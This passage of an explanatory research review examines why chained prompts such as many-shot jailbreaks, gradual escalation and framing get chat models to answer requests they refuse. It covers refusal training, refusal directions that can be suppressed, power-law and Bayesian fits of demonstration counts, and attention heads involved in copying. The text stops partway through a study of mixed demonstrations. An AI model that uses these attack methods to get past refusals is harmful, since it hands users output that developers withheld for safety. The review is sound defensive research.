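# How chained prompts exploit pattern copying and overgeneralisation in large language models

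## How a chat model reads a conversation and decides whether to refuse

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained further to answer questions, follow instructions, and decline requests that its developers consider harmful. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. Some jailbreaks use a single message. Others chain several prompts, so that a model that refuses a request sent on its own gives the answer at the end of a longer conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

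A harmless case has the same structure. Suppose a library runs a chat assistant for its readers and trains it never to reveal how a novel ends. The assistant will discuss authors, settings, prose style and themes, but if a reader asks who the murderer is, it declines. It can still produce the answer, because its training text included the complete novels. Like a commercial chat model, it has a broad ability and a narrow habit of declining that was added to it.

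### One sequence of tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Software converts the whole exchange into this sequence and adds special marker tokens to show where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, states that all language models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens". The final marker usually signals the start of an assistant turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of replying.

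From this sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Write x for the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it writes its next answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on to the end. A refusal is one more answer of this kind. It happens when an opening like "I'm sorry" becomes more probable than the opening of a helpful reply. Since x contains every earlier turn, every earlier turn can move those probabilities. (Companies often put filters around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs, but these are separate programs.)

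The model also doesn't keep a separate record of what it has agreed to. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with each request. Developers can even write the earlier assistant messages in that history themselves. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies offer to store the conversation for the developer, but this only changes who keeps the transcript. When a developer chains responses together, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. So if the library assistant declined to reveal an ending ten turns ago, that refusal affects it now only as text in the transcript, and would have no effect if the software dropped that turn.

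A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, has a window of 128,000 tokens. That is about the length of a novel, so a long conversation or a very long list of examples fits easily.

The role markers that show who wrote the earlier turns may matter little, but refusal depends quite heavily on the markers just before the model's answer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It compared the models' internal representation of the same final answer when the earlier turns carried their usual role markers and when the entire history was placed inside one user message. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that these models do not treat words marked as their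 own differently, though the test covered only five conversations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three open models refused 96 to 100 per cent of plainly harmful requests in the normal format, but only 59 to 85 per cent when the tokens that normally follow the user's message were missing.

### How training produces refusals

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and the result is called a base model. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, reports near-zero refusal in base models and reliable refusal in the same models after instruction training. A base version of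 the library assistant would complete a sentence about the last chapter as readily as any other sentence.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests together with good answers and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more probable. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers add harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up roughly 5 per cent of the examples, which was often enough to get safe responses to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

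For the library, that might mean five hundred questions about endings, each answered with a polite refusal, among ten thousand exchanges about books. Such a small set of refusals takes little work to produce, but it shows the assistant only a few of the ways someone could ask for an ending, compared with the many examples it sees of other requests about novels.

Developers often follow this with preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of answers to make the better-rated one more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, while limiting how much it changes. Direct preference optimisation skips the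 reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons.

In preference training for safety, the better answer in a pair can simply be a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model was instructed to produce, and chose the model's own. *How I Aligned Your Model* took its pairs from the fine-tuned model's own answers, and most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model never complied with them. This kind of training does little for requests the model already refuses. It works on requests the model refuses only some of the time, and only if someone included them in the training data.

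*How I Aligned Your Model* found that the instruction training which makes attacks less successful also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. The library assistant might decline to say where a novel is set because the question resembles one about the plot. Partly for this reason, OpenAI moved away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5, which rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. An assistant trained this way could explain how detective novels mislead their readers without naming the culprit. An attack therefore has not necessarily succeeded when the model doesn't refuse. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge rates as harmful, within a stated number of attempts.

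### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone why a model refused, so they also study its internal computations. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each token's activation can draw on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a message carries information about the whole context up to that point.

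Many researchers suspect that a model represents a property of text as a direction in this space of vectors. For example, they can find a direction by subtracting the average activation for questions about settings from the average for questions about endings. The result is a vector that points from the settings group to the endings group. Researchers can measure how far along this direction a new question lies. They can also add some of the vector to the model's activations and see what the model does.

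A probe is a more flexible measuring tool. It is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on the activations from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, and the probes classified unseen examples of the same kind with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about harmfulness, but the model may not use it. A probe trained on isolated exchanges may also misread a long conversation. Pushing gives better evidence about causes because it changes the activations without changing the text.

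The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction on which refusal depended. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models came from several developers, some of whom had used preference optimisation for safety and some only fine-tuning, so the finding did not appear to depend on one training method.

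Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal, although the directions act much like a single switch. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of questions that lack necessary information or ask for something beyond the model's abilities. Each type had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Pushing along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the safety direction was more selective, because safety refusals collapsed while other types persisted at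 rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of closely matched questions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal largely overlapped, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, and the features specific to each reason became prominent only in later layers. Son, Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the grounds. If they are right, the explanation given with a refusal is poor evidence of what triggered it.

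The most important amendment for jailbreaks is Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Activations at the last token of the user's message clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later, after the markers that close the message, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmful requests that the models wrongly answered still clustered with other harmful requests at the earlier position.

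To test this causally, the researchers took harmless requests, appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and shifted the model's internal activations along each direction. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction moved the answer from no towards yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no, as expected if that direction represents declining rather than judging harm. They also found that certain single-message jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. In the library example, the assistant could recognise that a question is about an ending and still answer it. The three models had seven or eight billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the largest commercial models are organised the same way.

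### Three routes to an ending

One way for a reader to get a novel's ending from the model is to fill the context with questions about other novels, each followed by an answer that gives the ending away, and put her real question last. Each pair of request and answer is a demonstration, which shows the model a way of responding. A many-shot attack is a jailbreak that fills the context with many demonstrations of harmful compliance.

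She could also approach by small steps, asking about the heroine, then her troubles in the later chapters, then the mood of the final scene. This is gradual escalation, a jailbreak spread over several turns that each look acceptable when read alone. In the version Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the questions also refer back to the model's earlier answers. She could instead say that she is preparing a lecture on how Victorian novels resolve their inheritance plots. Researchers call this framing, meaning the purpose, role or setting stated around a request.

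Three causes could explain why chained prompts work. One is pattern copying, in which the model continues a regularity in its context, such as a format, a tone or a habit of complying. If the context contains forty questions, each answered with an ending, the likely answer to the next question is another ending. Pattern copying is a form of in-context learning, in which examples in the context change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

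A different proposal, drifting judgement, is that the surrounding talk of characters and chapters changes how the model represents the final question, so that it no longer stands out as a request for a secret. Given the work of Zhao and colleagues, this proposal needs to be split into two possibilities. The model's representation of harm might weaken, or it might stay steady while the refusal signal weakens.

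Uneven generalisation requires no change during the conversation. The library trained its assistant to refuse blunt questions from ordinary readers, but pre-training had covered millions of lecture notes, critical essays and plot summaries. The assistant is therefore able to help with the lecture, and its refusal training doesn't extend to that request. This condition is known as mismatched generalisation.

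These proposals lead to different predictions. If copying is the cause, more demonstrations should have a larger effect, and demonstrations of refusal should have the opposite effect. If judgement drifts, the activations for the same final answer should shift as earlier turns accumulate. If uneven generalisation is enough by itself, the lecture request should succeed as the first message.

But the causes can act together, and they do not match the three routes one to one. A long scholarly conversation that moves gradually towards the ending contains many examples of the assistant complying, places harmless text around the last question, and has a purpose that the refusal training never covered. The reader got her ending in such a conversation, but that is very little evidence about which of the three causes was responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to change one cause and hold the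 others constant.

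## How repeated examples change the next answer

Pattern copying is the easiest of the proposed causes to test, because an experimenter can vary the number of demonstrations and nothing else. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues did this with hundreds of demonstrations at a time. Earlier researchers had tried only a handful, because context windows of around 4,000 tokens left little room for more. During 2023 the longest windows grew to ten million tokens.

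### From five demonstrations to 256

Each prompt in the study contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant answered one objectionable question after another, followed by the question the researchers wanted answered. The model under test had written none of the earlier answers. The researchers tried three kinds of behaviour: answering harmful requests, answering yes-or-no personality questions as a psychopath might, and insulting a user who had asked something harmless. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0 and compared it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

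On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations did not work, while 256 worked consistently. For harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens of context. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models. These models are now several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models behave, but the regularities behind those rates are of more lasting interest.

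The models learned something more general than the layout of the demonstrations. The researchers swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and the effect still grew with the number of demonstrations at about the same rate. They also tested demonstrations that didn't match the topic of the final question. Demonstrations about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations about deception.

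If the library assistant has already revealed the endings of forty detective novels, it might still not reveal the ending of a romance, but forty endings from many genres might lead it to do so. It can't get the romance's ending by repeating earlier answers, because that ending appears nowhere in the context, so it has to pick up the habit of revealing endings.

### The power law

Success rates are a crude measure when a model almost never complies. If it refuses 100 times out of 100 after five demonstrations and again after ten, the rate can't show whether the extra five had any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability, p, that the model gave to a particular harmful answer, and converted it to −ln p, called surprisal. Surprisal is 0 for an answer with probability 1, 0.69 for probability 0.5, and 4.6 for probability 0.01.

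The average surprisal fell along a power law:

average surprisal after n demonstrations = C × n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the starting height, α sets how fast the surprisal falls, and K is the floor it would approach with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose that for the library assistant C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The surprisal of an answer that reveals an ending is 8 after one demonstration, 4 after four, 2 after sixteen and 1 after sixty-four. The matching probabilities are about 0.0003, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37. Every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the surprisal, so the points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

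This is why a many-shot attack can seem to begin suddenly. The first four demonstrations in the example reduce the answer's surprisal more than the next sixty do, but they raise its probability only from 0.0003 to 0.02, which a test of twenty questions would probably miss.

Anil and colleagues found similar curves on six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They take this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, but different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. If they are right, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without also harming in-context learning, which users rely on whenever they show a model a few examples of the output they want.

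Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations and had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the context. On many tasks, the models that were better at learning from examples were also easier to attack with them.

### What safety training did to the line

The intercept of the straight line reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the outset, and the slope reflects how much each further demonstration helps the attacker. Safety training could raise the intercept, so that an attacker needs more demonstrations, or reduce the slope to zero, so that no number of demonstrations is enough.

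Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and slope through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. In the library example, if C rises from 8 to 16, the assistant reaches a surprisal of 1 after 256 demonstrations instead of 64. Because the axes are logarithmic, raising the line by a fixed amount multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. That could be enough protection for a model with a short context window, but it is less reassuring when the window can hold several novels.

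They then trained against the attack itself by pairing contexts of up to ten harmful demonstrations with harmless final responses, and tested with up to thirty demonstrations. The intercept rose again, but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on contexts like these gave a similar result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family.

But a later experiment did change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks with proper refusals and ordinary conversations. (Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study.) For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, practically flat. It also flattened on two sets of harmful questions from sources not used in training, but a downward slope of −0.011 remained on the set that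 shared its source with the training data.

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Ackerman and Panickssery used a small model and trained it on contexts with up to 65 demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues stopped at ten. The context window limited Ackerman and Panickssery's tests to 48 demonstrations, and a line that is flat up to 48 may not stay flat up to 500. Still, their result rules out the claim that fine-tuning can move only the intercept.

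### Demonstrations as evidence

The power law describes how fast the effect grows but doesn't explain why demonstrations have an effect. One explanation is that a model reads many kinds of text during pre-training, and it predicts the next words better if it can work out which kind it is reading. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model behaves as though it starts with a probability for each way the text might continue and revises those probabilities as it reads more evidence. The library assistant is unlikely to reveal an ending at first, but each demonstration in which an assistant reveals one makes it more likely to do so.

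Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this into a formula. It uses the odds of a behaviour, meaning the probability that the model shows it divided by the probability that it doesn't. After N demonstrations,

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

The term b is the prior, the log odds before any demonstration. The second term is the accumulated evidence, and γ sets its overall strength. When the log odds equal 0, the behaviour has a probability of one half.

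In an invented example, the library assistant has a prior of −6 and the evidence equals the square root of N, so γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Demonstrations (N) | Evidence (√N) | Log odds | Probability of revealing the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

The log odds keep rising, but more and more slowly. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that stays near zero, climbs quickly through the middle and levels off near one. The assistant is equally likely to reveal or withhold the ending at 36 demonstrations, because the square root of 36 is 6, which cancels the prior of −6. If training had lowered the prior to −12, that point would have come at 144 demonstrations.

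Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets concerned harmful traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and the other two concerned moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not adopt the persona by always giving the same answer. Each context held between 0 and 128 demonstrations. They ran most of the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

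The researchers also pushed the models' activations along a direction associated with each persona, a technique others have used to turn refusals on and off. In their model, a push adds a fixed amount to the log odds whatever the context contains. In the library example, adding 2 moves the crossover from 36 demonstrations to 16, and subtracting 2 moves it to 64. The measured curves shifted sideways in roughly this way. The account's most distinctive success is that it predicts how changes to the text and changes to the activations combine.

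Across the five sets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on data held out from the fitting. The held-out data came from particular strengths of push, and the fit had already used contexts of every length up to 128. The result therefore shows that the formula can predict the effect of an untried strength, but not that it can use the first twenty demonstrations alone to predict what happens at a hundred.

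Other results in the study suggest where the formula stops working. Very strong pushes broke the pattern, and the answers drifted towards chance. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, pushing had no clear effect. For traits that the models already tended to express, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. The formula still held, with a correlation of 0.96, in a task without personas, where Llama had to learn scrambled labels for financial news. But the evidence for this precise formula comes from choosing between a few one-word answers, which is much simpler than writing a harmful reply.

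The larger Llama model began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues saw in larger Claude models. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for newer systems in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They studied models that accept images as well as text, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, and report that attacks became more successful across multiple models as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. So the dose effect still appears in models newer than those of 2023. Their formula gives each demonstration a constant average weight, while Bigelow and colleagues use a shrinking weight, and a rising success rate is consistent with both.

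### How the sigmoid relates to the power law

Bigelow and colleagues took the exponent in their formula from the power law. They began with an ideal learner, for which every demonstration counts equally, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly, so the researchers assumed that the surprisal of the nth demonstration, above its floor, equals A/n^α. Each demonstration then adds less evidence than the one before. Summing these amounts over N demonstrations gives approximately A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α). In the worked example, the first 16 demonstrations supply 4 units of evidence, and the next 48 supply another 4.

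Although the derivation assumes a power law at one step, the resulting curve is not a power law. In the worked example, the surprisal of an answer that reveals the ending is 2.1 at 16 demonstrations, 0.69 at 36, 0.13 at 64 and 0.02 at 100. On logarithmic axes these points bend sharply downwards, whereas a power law without a floor would give a straight line.

The two curves may be hard to tell apart in practice because noisy measurements over a limited range can fit either one. Anil and colleagues also averaged the surprisal over many questions, and the questions that a model still resists contribute most to that average. The average could therefore keep falling slowly after the model had begun to comply with most questions.

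In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues compared their own Bayesian formula for how demonstrations change a model's answers with the power law and two other curves. They used seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and filled the context windows with demonstrations. The four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better in one demanding test on small models that the researchers had trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5 per cent of a curve and used to predict the rest, it had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. The researchers don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well.

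The Bayesian account still helps to interpret safety training. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On their reading, instruction tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour but left the model just as able to learn it from demonstrations. This is the Bayesian counterpart of a line that moves up without changing its slope. With enough demonstrations, both versions were about equally likely to behave unsafely.

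Their experiments on artificial data complicate this a little. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation also changed what the small models had learned about each type of text, and all the formulas fitted worse as that training continued. Whether post-training leaves the response to demonstrations unchanged may therefore depend on the kind and amount of training, which would also make Ackerman and Panickssery's result less surprising.

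### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the effect differently in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They argue that reading harmful demonstrations changes a model's computation as if the model had been fine-tuned on them, though the change would last only while the demonstrations stay in the context.

The idea comes from research on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In fine-tuning, developers use gradient descent to adjust a model's weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained transformers on regression problems, such as fitting a line to points. The trained networks imitated gradient descent on the examples in their context, without any change to their weights. One theoretical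 analysis found that the best solution for such a network amounts to a single step of gradient descent, and that stacking layers allows one step per layer. However, a network trained only on regression problems may not be a good model of a chat assistant, and the experiments don't settle whether it is.

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of the process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They placed between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful question and recorded the activation at the final token. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They fitted two such directions to harmful and harmless prompts sent on their own. After one demonstration, the activations lay among those of the harmful prompts. The activations for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay progressively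 closer to the harmless side, and those for 16 had reached it.

That orderly movement shows that the effect builds up gradually inside the model as well as in its answers. But the picture shows only two of the thousands of dimensions, so it hides any movement in the others, and those two may not be the ones that determine whether the model refuses. A long context might also shift the activations through its length alone, and only a comparison with harmless demonstrations of the same length could rule that out. The picture also cannot show whether the model had stopped representing the question as harmful or still represented it as harmful but no longer tended to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

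The drift in activations is not evidence for fine-tuning in particular, because activations would presumably also shift if the model were doing Bayesian updating.

The claim that demonstrations act like fine-tuning therefore rests on the mathematics, which supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw. They say they prove that processing the demonstrations is "functionally equivalent to gradient-based fine-tuning on harmful data". They define the new activation as the one the model would have after a small gradient step on the demonstrations, then work out, to a first approximation, which way that step would move the activation. This correctly describes what a small step of fine-tuning would do, but the definition assumes that the demonstrations act like such a step, which is what the proof needed to show.

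Earlier work gives the assumption some support by rewriting the influence of each piece of context as a small change to the weights of one layer. But this rewriting works for any context, including a recipe or a weather report. For the claim about harmful fine-tuning to hold, the change must also move the weights in the same direction as training on the harmful answers would.

The approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and a shift that moves a question from the harmful side to the harmless side, turning a refusal into an answer, may not be small. The formula also divides by the number of demonstrations, so sixteen similar demonstrations pull about as strongly as one. It therefore gives no reason to expect the drift to grow as similar demonstrations accumulate, which is the growth Chen and colleagues set out to explain. Their equation for actual fine-tuning adds up the contributions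 and would predict growth, but they use the average for demonstrations in the context.

Researchers could directly test whether demonstrations in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and comparing how the activations change in each case. Until there is good evidence of that kind, temporary fine-tuning is best treated as an analogy. It has been useful because it led Chen and colleagues to a defence built on a single demonstration of refusal.

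### Copying inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that do the copying. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the current token's activation. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. When a novel introduces an Inspector Quillfeather, an induction head can supply the surname the next time "Inspector" appears, even though no one has used that name before.

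*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models and in tasks that involve more than literal repetition. Anil and colleagues analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads and found that both produce power laws like the ones they had measured. They left it to later work to establish whether either mechanism operates in a real model during a many-shot attack.

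The most informative experiment on harmful copying, reported in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), predates the many-shot study. Models saw up to 40 demonstrations with labels that were all wrong in a consistent way, then classified short texts by sentiment, topic or similar properties. For example, the demonstrations might label every positive film review negative and every negative one positive. The models became less accurate, partly because they copied the pattern. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, chose the wrong label implied by the demonstrations about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did at the start.

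The researchers then converted each model's activation after every layer into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. Correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar accuracy in the early layers, but after a certain depth, accuracy with incorrect demonstrations fell. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 for almost every task. The earlier layers had moved the prediction towards the right answer, and the later layers replaced it with the one that fitted the pattern.

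Attention heads in those later layers were largely responsible in GPT-J. With incorrect demonstrations, the model classified 37 per cent of the texts correctly, which rose to 48 per cent when the researchers disabled all the late attention heads. Disabling the other components of the same layers made almost no difference. The researchers then searched for heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made those labels more probable, which they called false induction heads. Disabling five of them, about 1 per cent of all the model's heads, closed the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by 38.9 per cent on average. Disabling five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, but the heads also affected copying on the realistic tasks.

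This is causal evidence, unlike the drift in activations, but it has limits. Disabling the five heads left more than half the gap. In the larger GPT-NeoX, disabling the late attention heads didn't improve accuracy at all. All the models are old, and every task involved choosing a label.

That last limit matters most for jailbreaks, because the answer to a new harmful question isn't in the context to be copied, as a wrong label would be. An induction head that only copies literally could at most make the model begin its reply with the same words as the earlier answers. This may have some effect, since the opening words largely determine whether a reply is a refusal. But literal copying can't easily explain why mixed demonstrations work on a topic they don't include while demonstrations from a single topic fail.

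A mechanism that carries the task instead of the words would be a better candidate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads in GPT-J that pass on a representation of the task in the demonstrations, such as turning singular nouns into plurals or naming a country's capital. Some of the influential heads, but not all, behaved like induction heads when given random repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise concludes that function vector heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated. Demonstrations that reveal endings might pass on a task like "answer the question in full" by the same route. However, a habit of complying is very different from forming plurals or naming capitals, and these experiments didn't test for it.

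### Which of these explanations compete

Most of these accounts answer different questions, so a researcher can accept several of them together. The power law summarises measurements without explaining their cause. In the Bayesian account, a model's answers depend on a starting tendency and the accumulated evidence. Attention heads could gather that evidence. Bigelow and colleagues do not specify how a model carries out the updating, and induction heads are compatible with their formula. Halawi and colleagues suggest where in the network the context overrides the starting tendency.

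If temporary fine-tuning means only that demonstrations nudge the activations in a consistent direction, it could describe the same process as the Bayesian account in other terms. Taken literally, it is a stronger claim, because fine-tuning can teach a model something it has never done, whereas Bayesian updating shifts weight among behaviours the model already has. An ordinary jailbreak can't separate the two, because pre-training has already supplied the information and plenty of examples of people answering questions. A novel task would be a better test, and the scrambled financial labels come closest to one. Llama needed far more demonstrations for them than for the personas, but the Bayesian account would also predict that, since a scrambled code should start with a very low probability.

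Explanations of what models learn from the demonstrations conflict, but the experiments favour the view that models infer a habit rather than copy words or formats. If models were copying, new labels and new topics should have weakened the attack. New labels didn't, and new topics did so only when the demonstrations were too alike. The experiments don't settle how broad the habit is. The demonstrations in the many-shot attacks were all harmful, so models could have inferred a habit of answering harmful questions or of answering any question. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) separates the two by mixing harmless examples with harmful ones.

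## What earlier compliance and refusals teach the model

If demonstrations taught a model to answer any question at all, the effect would extend well beyond many-shot attacks. Any long, friendly chat would weaken the model's refusals a little, because ordinary conversations consist mostly of answered questions.

### Harmless and harmful examples

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Sihui Dai and Mann Patel mixed harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with an innocent request, and harmful demonstrations, in which it helps with a harmful one, in the same conversation. They compared three hypotheses about how such a history affects the answer to a new harmful request.

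According to the total-count hypothesis, only the number of demonstrations matters, so a model would be as likely to reveal an ending after sixty-four answers about prose style as after sixty-four revealed endings. According to the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful demonstrations matter, because a chat model already answers harmless questions and learns nothing new from another example. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter but not equally. Harmless demonstrations might add to the effect of the harmful ones, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or weaken it, which they call dilution.

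The tests used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B. The final requests were 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks. Each model received every query twice, each time after a different random selection of demonstrations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refused had written the answers in the demonstrations, so, as in the many-shot experiments, the tested models had not written the earlier answers themselves.

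A classifier judged whether each final reply was a refusal, and the compliance rate is the share of replies that were not. This is a looser measure than attack success, because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. That may partly explain why the rates were fairly high before any demonstrations: 33.8 per cent for Llama, 22.4 for Gemma, 15.7 for OLMo and 10.3 for GPT-OSS.

Dai and Patel first varied the share of harmful demonstrations while holding the total number fixed, at totals from 4 to 128. Compliance hardly changed in GPT-OSS, but it generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which would not have happened if only the total mattered.

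Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for all four models, but the case against it is weak for GPT-OSS. They repeated the test with harmless demonstrations, made by rewriting the harmful requests with roughly the same sentence structure. GPT-OSS then showed no significant difference at any size. Both kinds of demonstration had little effect on it, so its results provide little evidence about which kind counts.

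For the other three models, the rewrites and the harmless requests that merely sound risky both produced the same trend as general conversation. The results depended on whether the assistant had helped with something harmful, rather than on the topic or style of the examples.

To find out whether harmless demonstrations have any effect of their own, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

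log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ × log(H + 1) + β₂ × log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B is the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect. A negative value means dilution, and a positive value means amplification. The last column below uses natural logarithms to convert each coefficient into the change in the odds of compliance when 31 harmless demonstrations are added to a context that had none.

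| Model | β₂ | Result | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | Not significant | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | 1.12 |

If the harmful demonstrations had brought Gemma's probability of complying to one half, adding 31 harmless ones would reduce it to one third.

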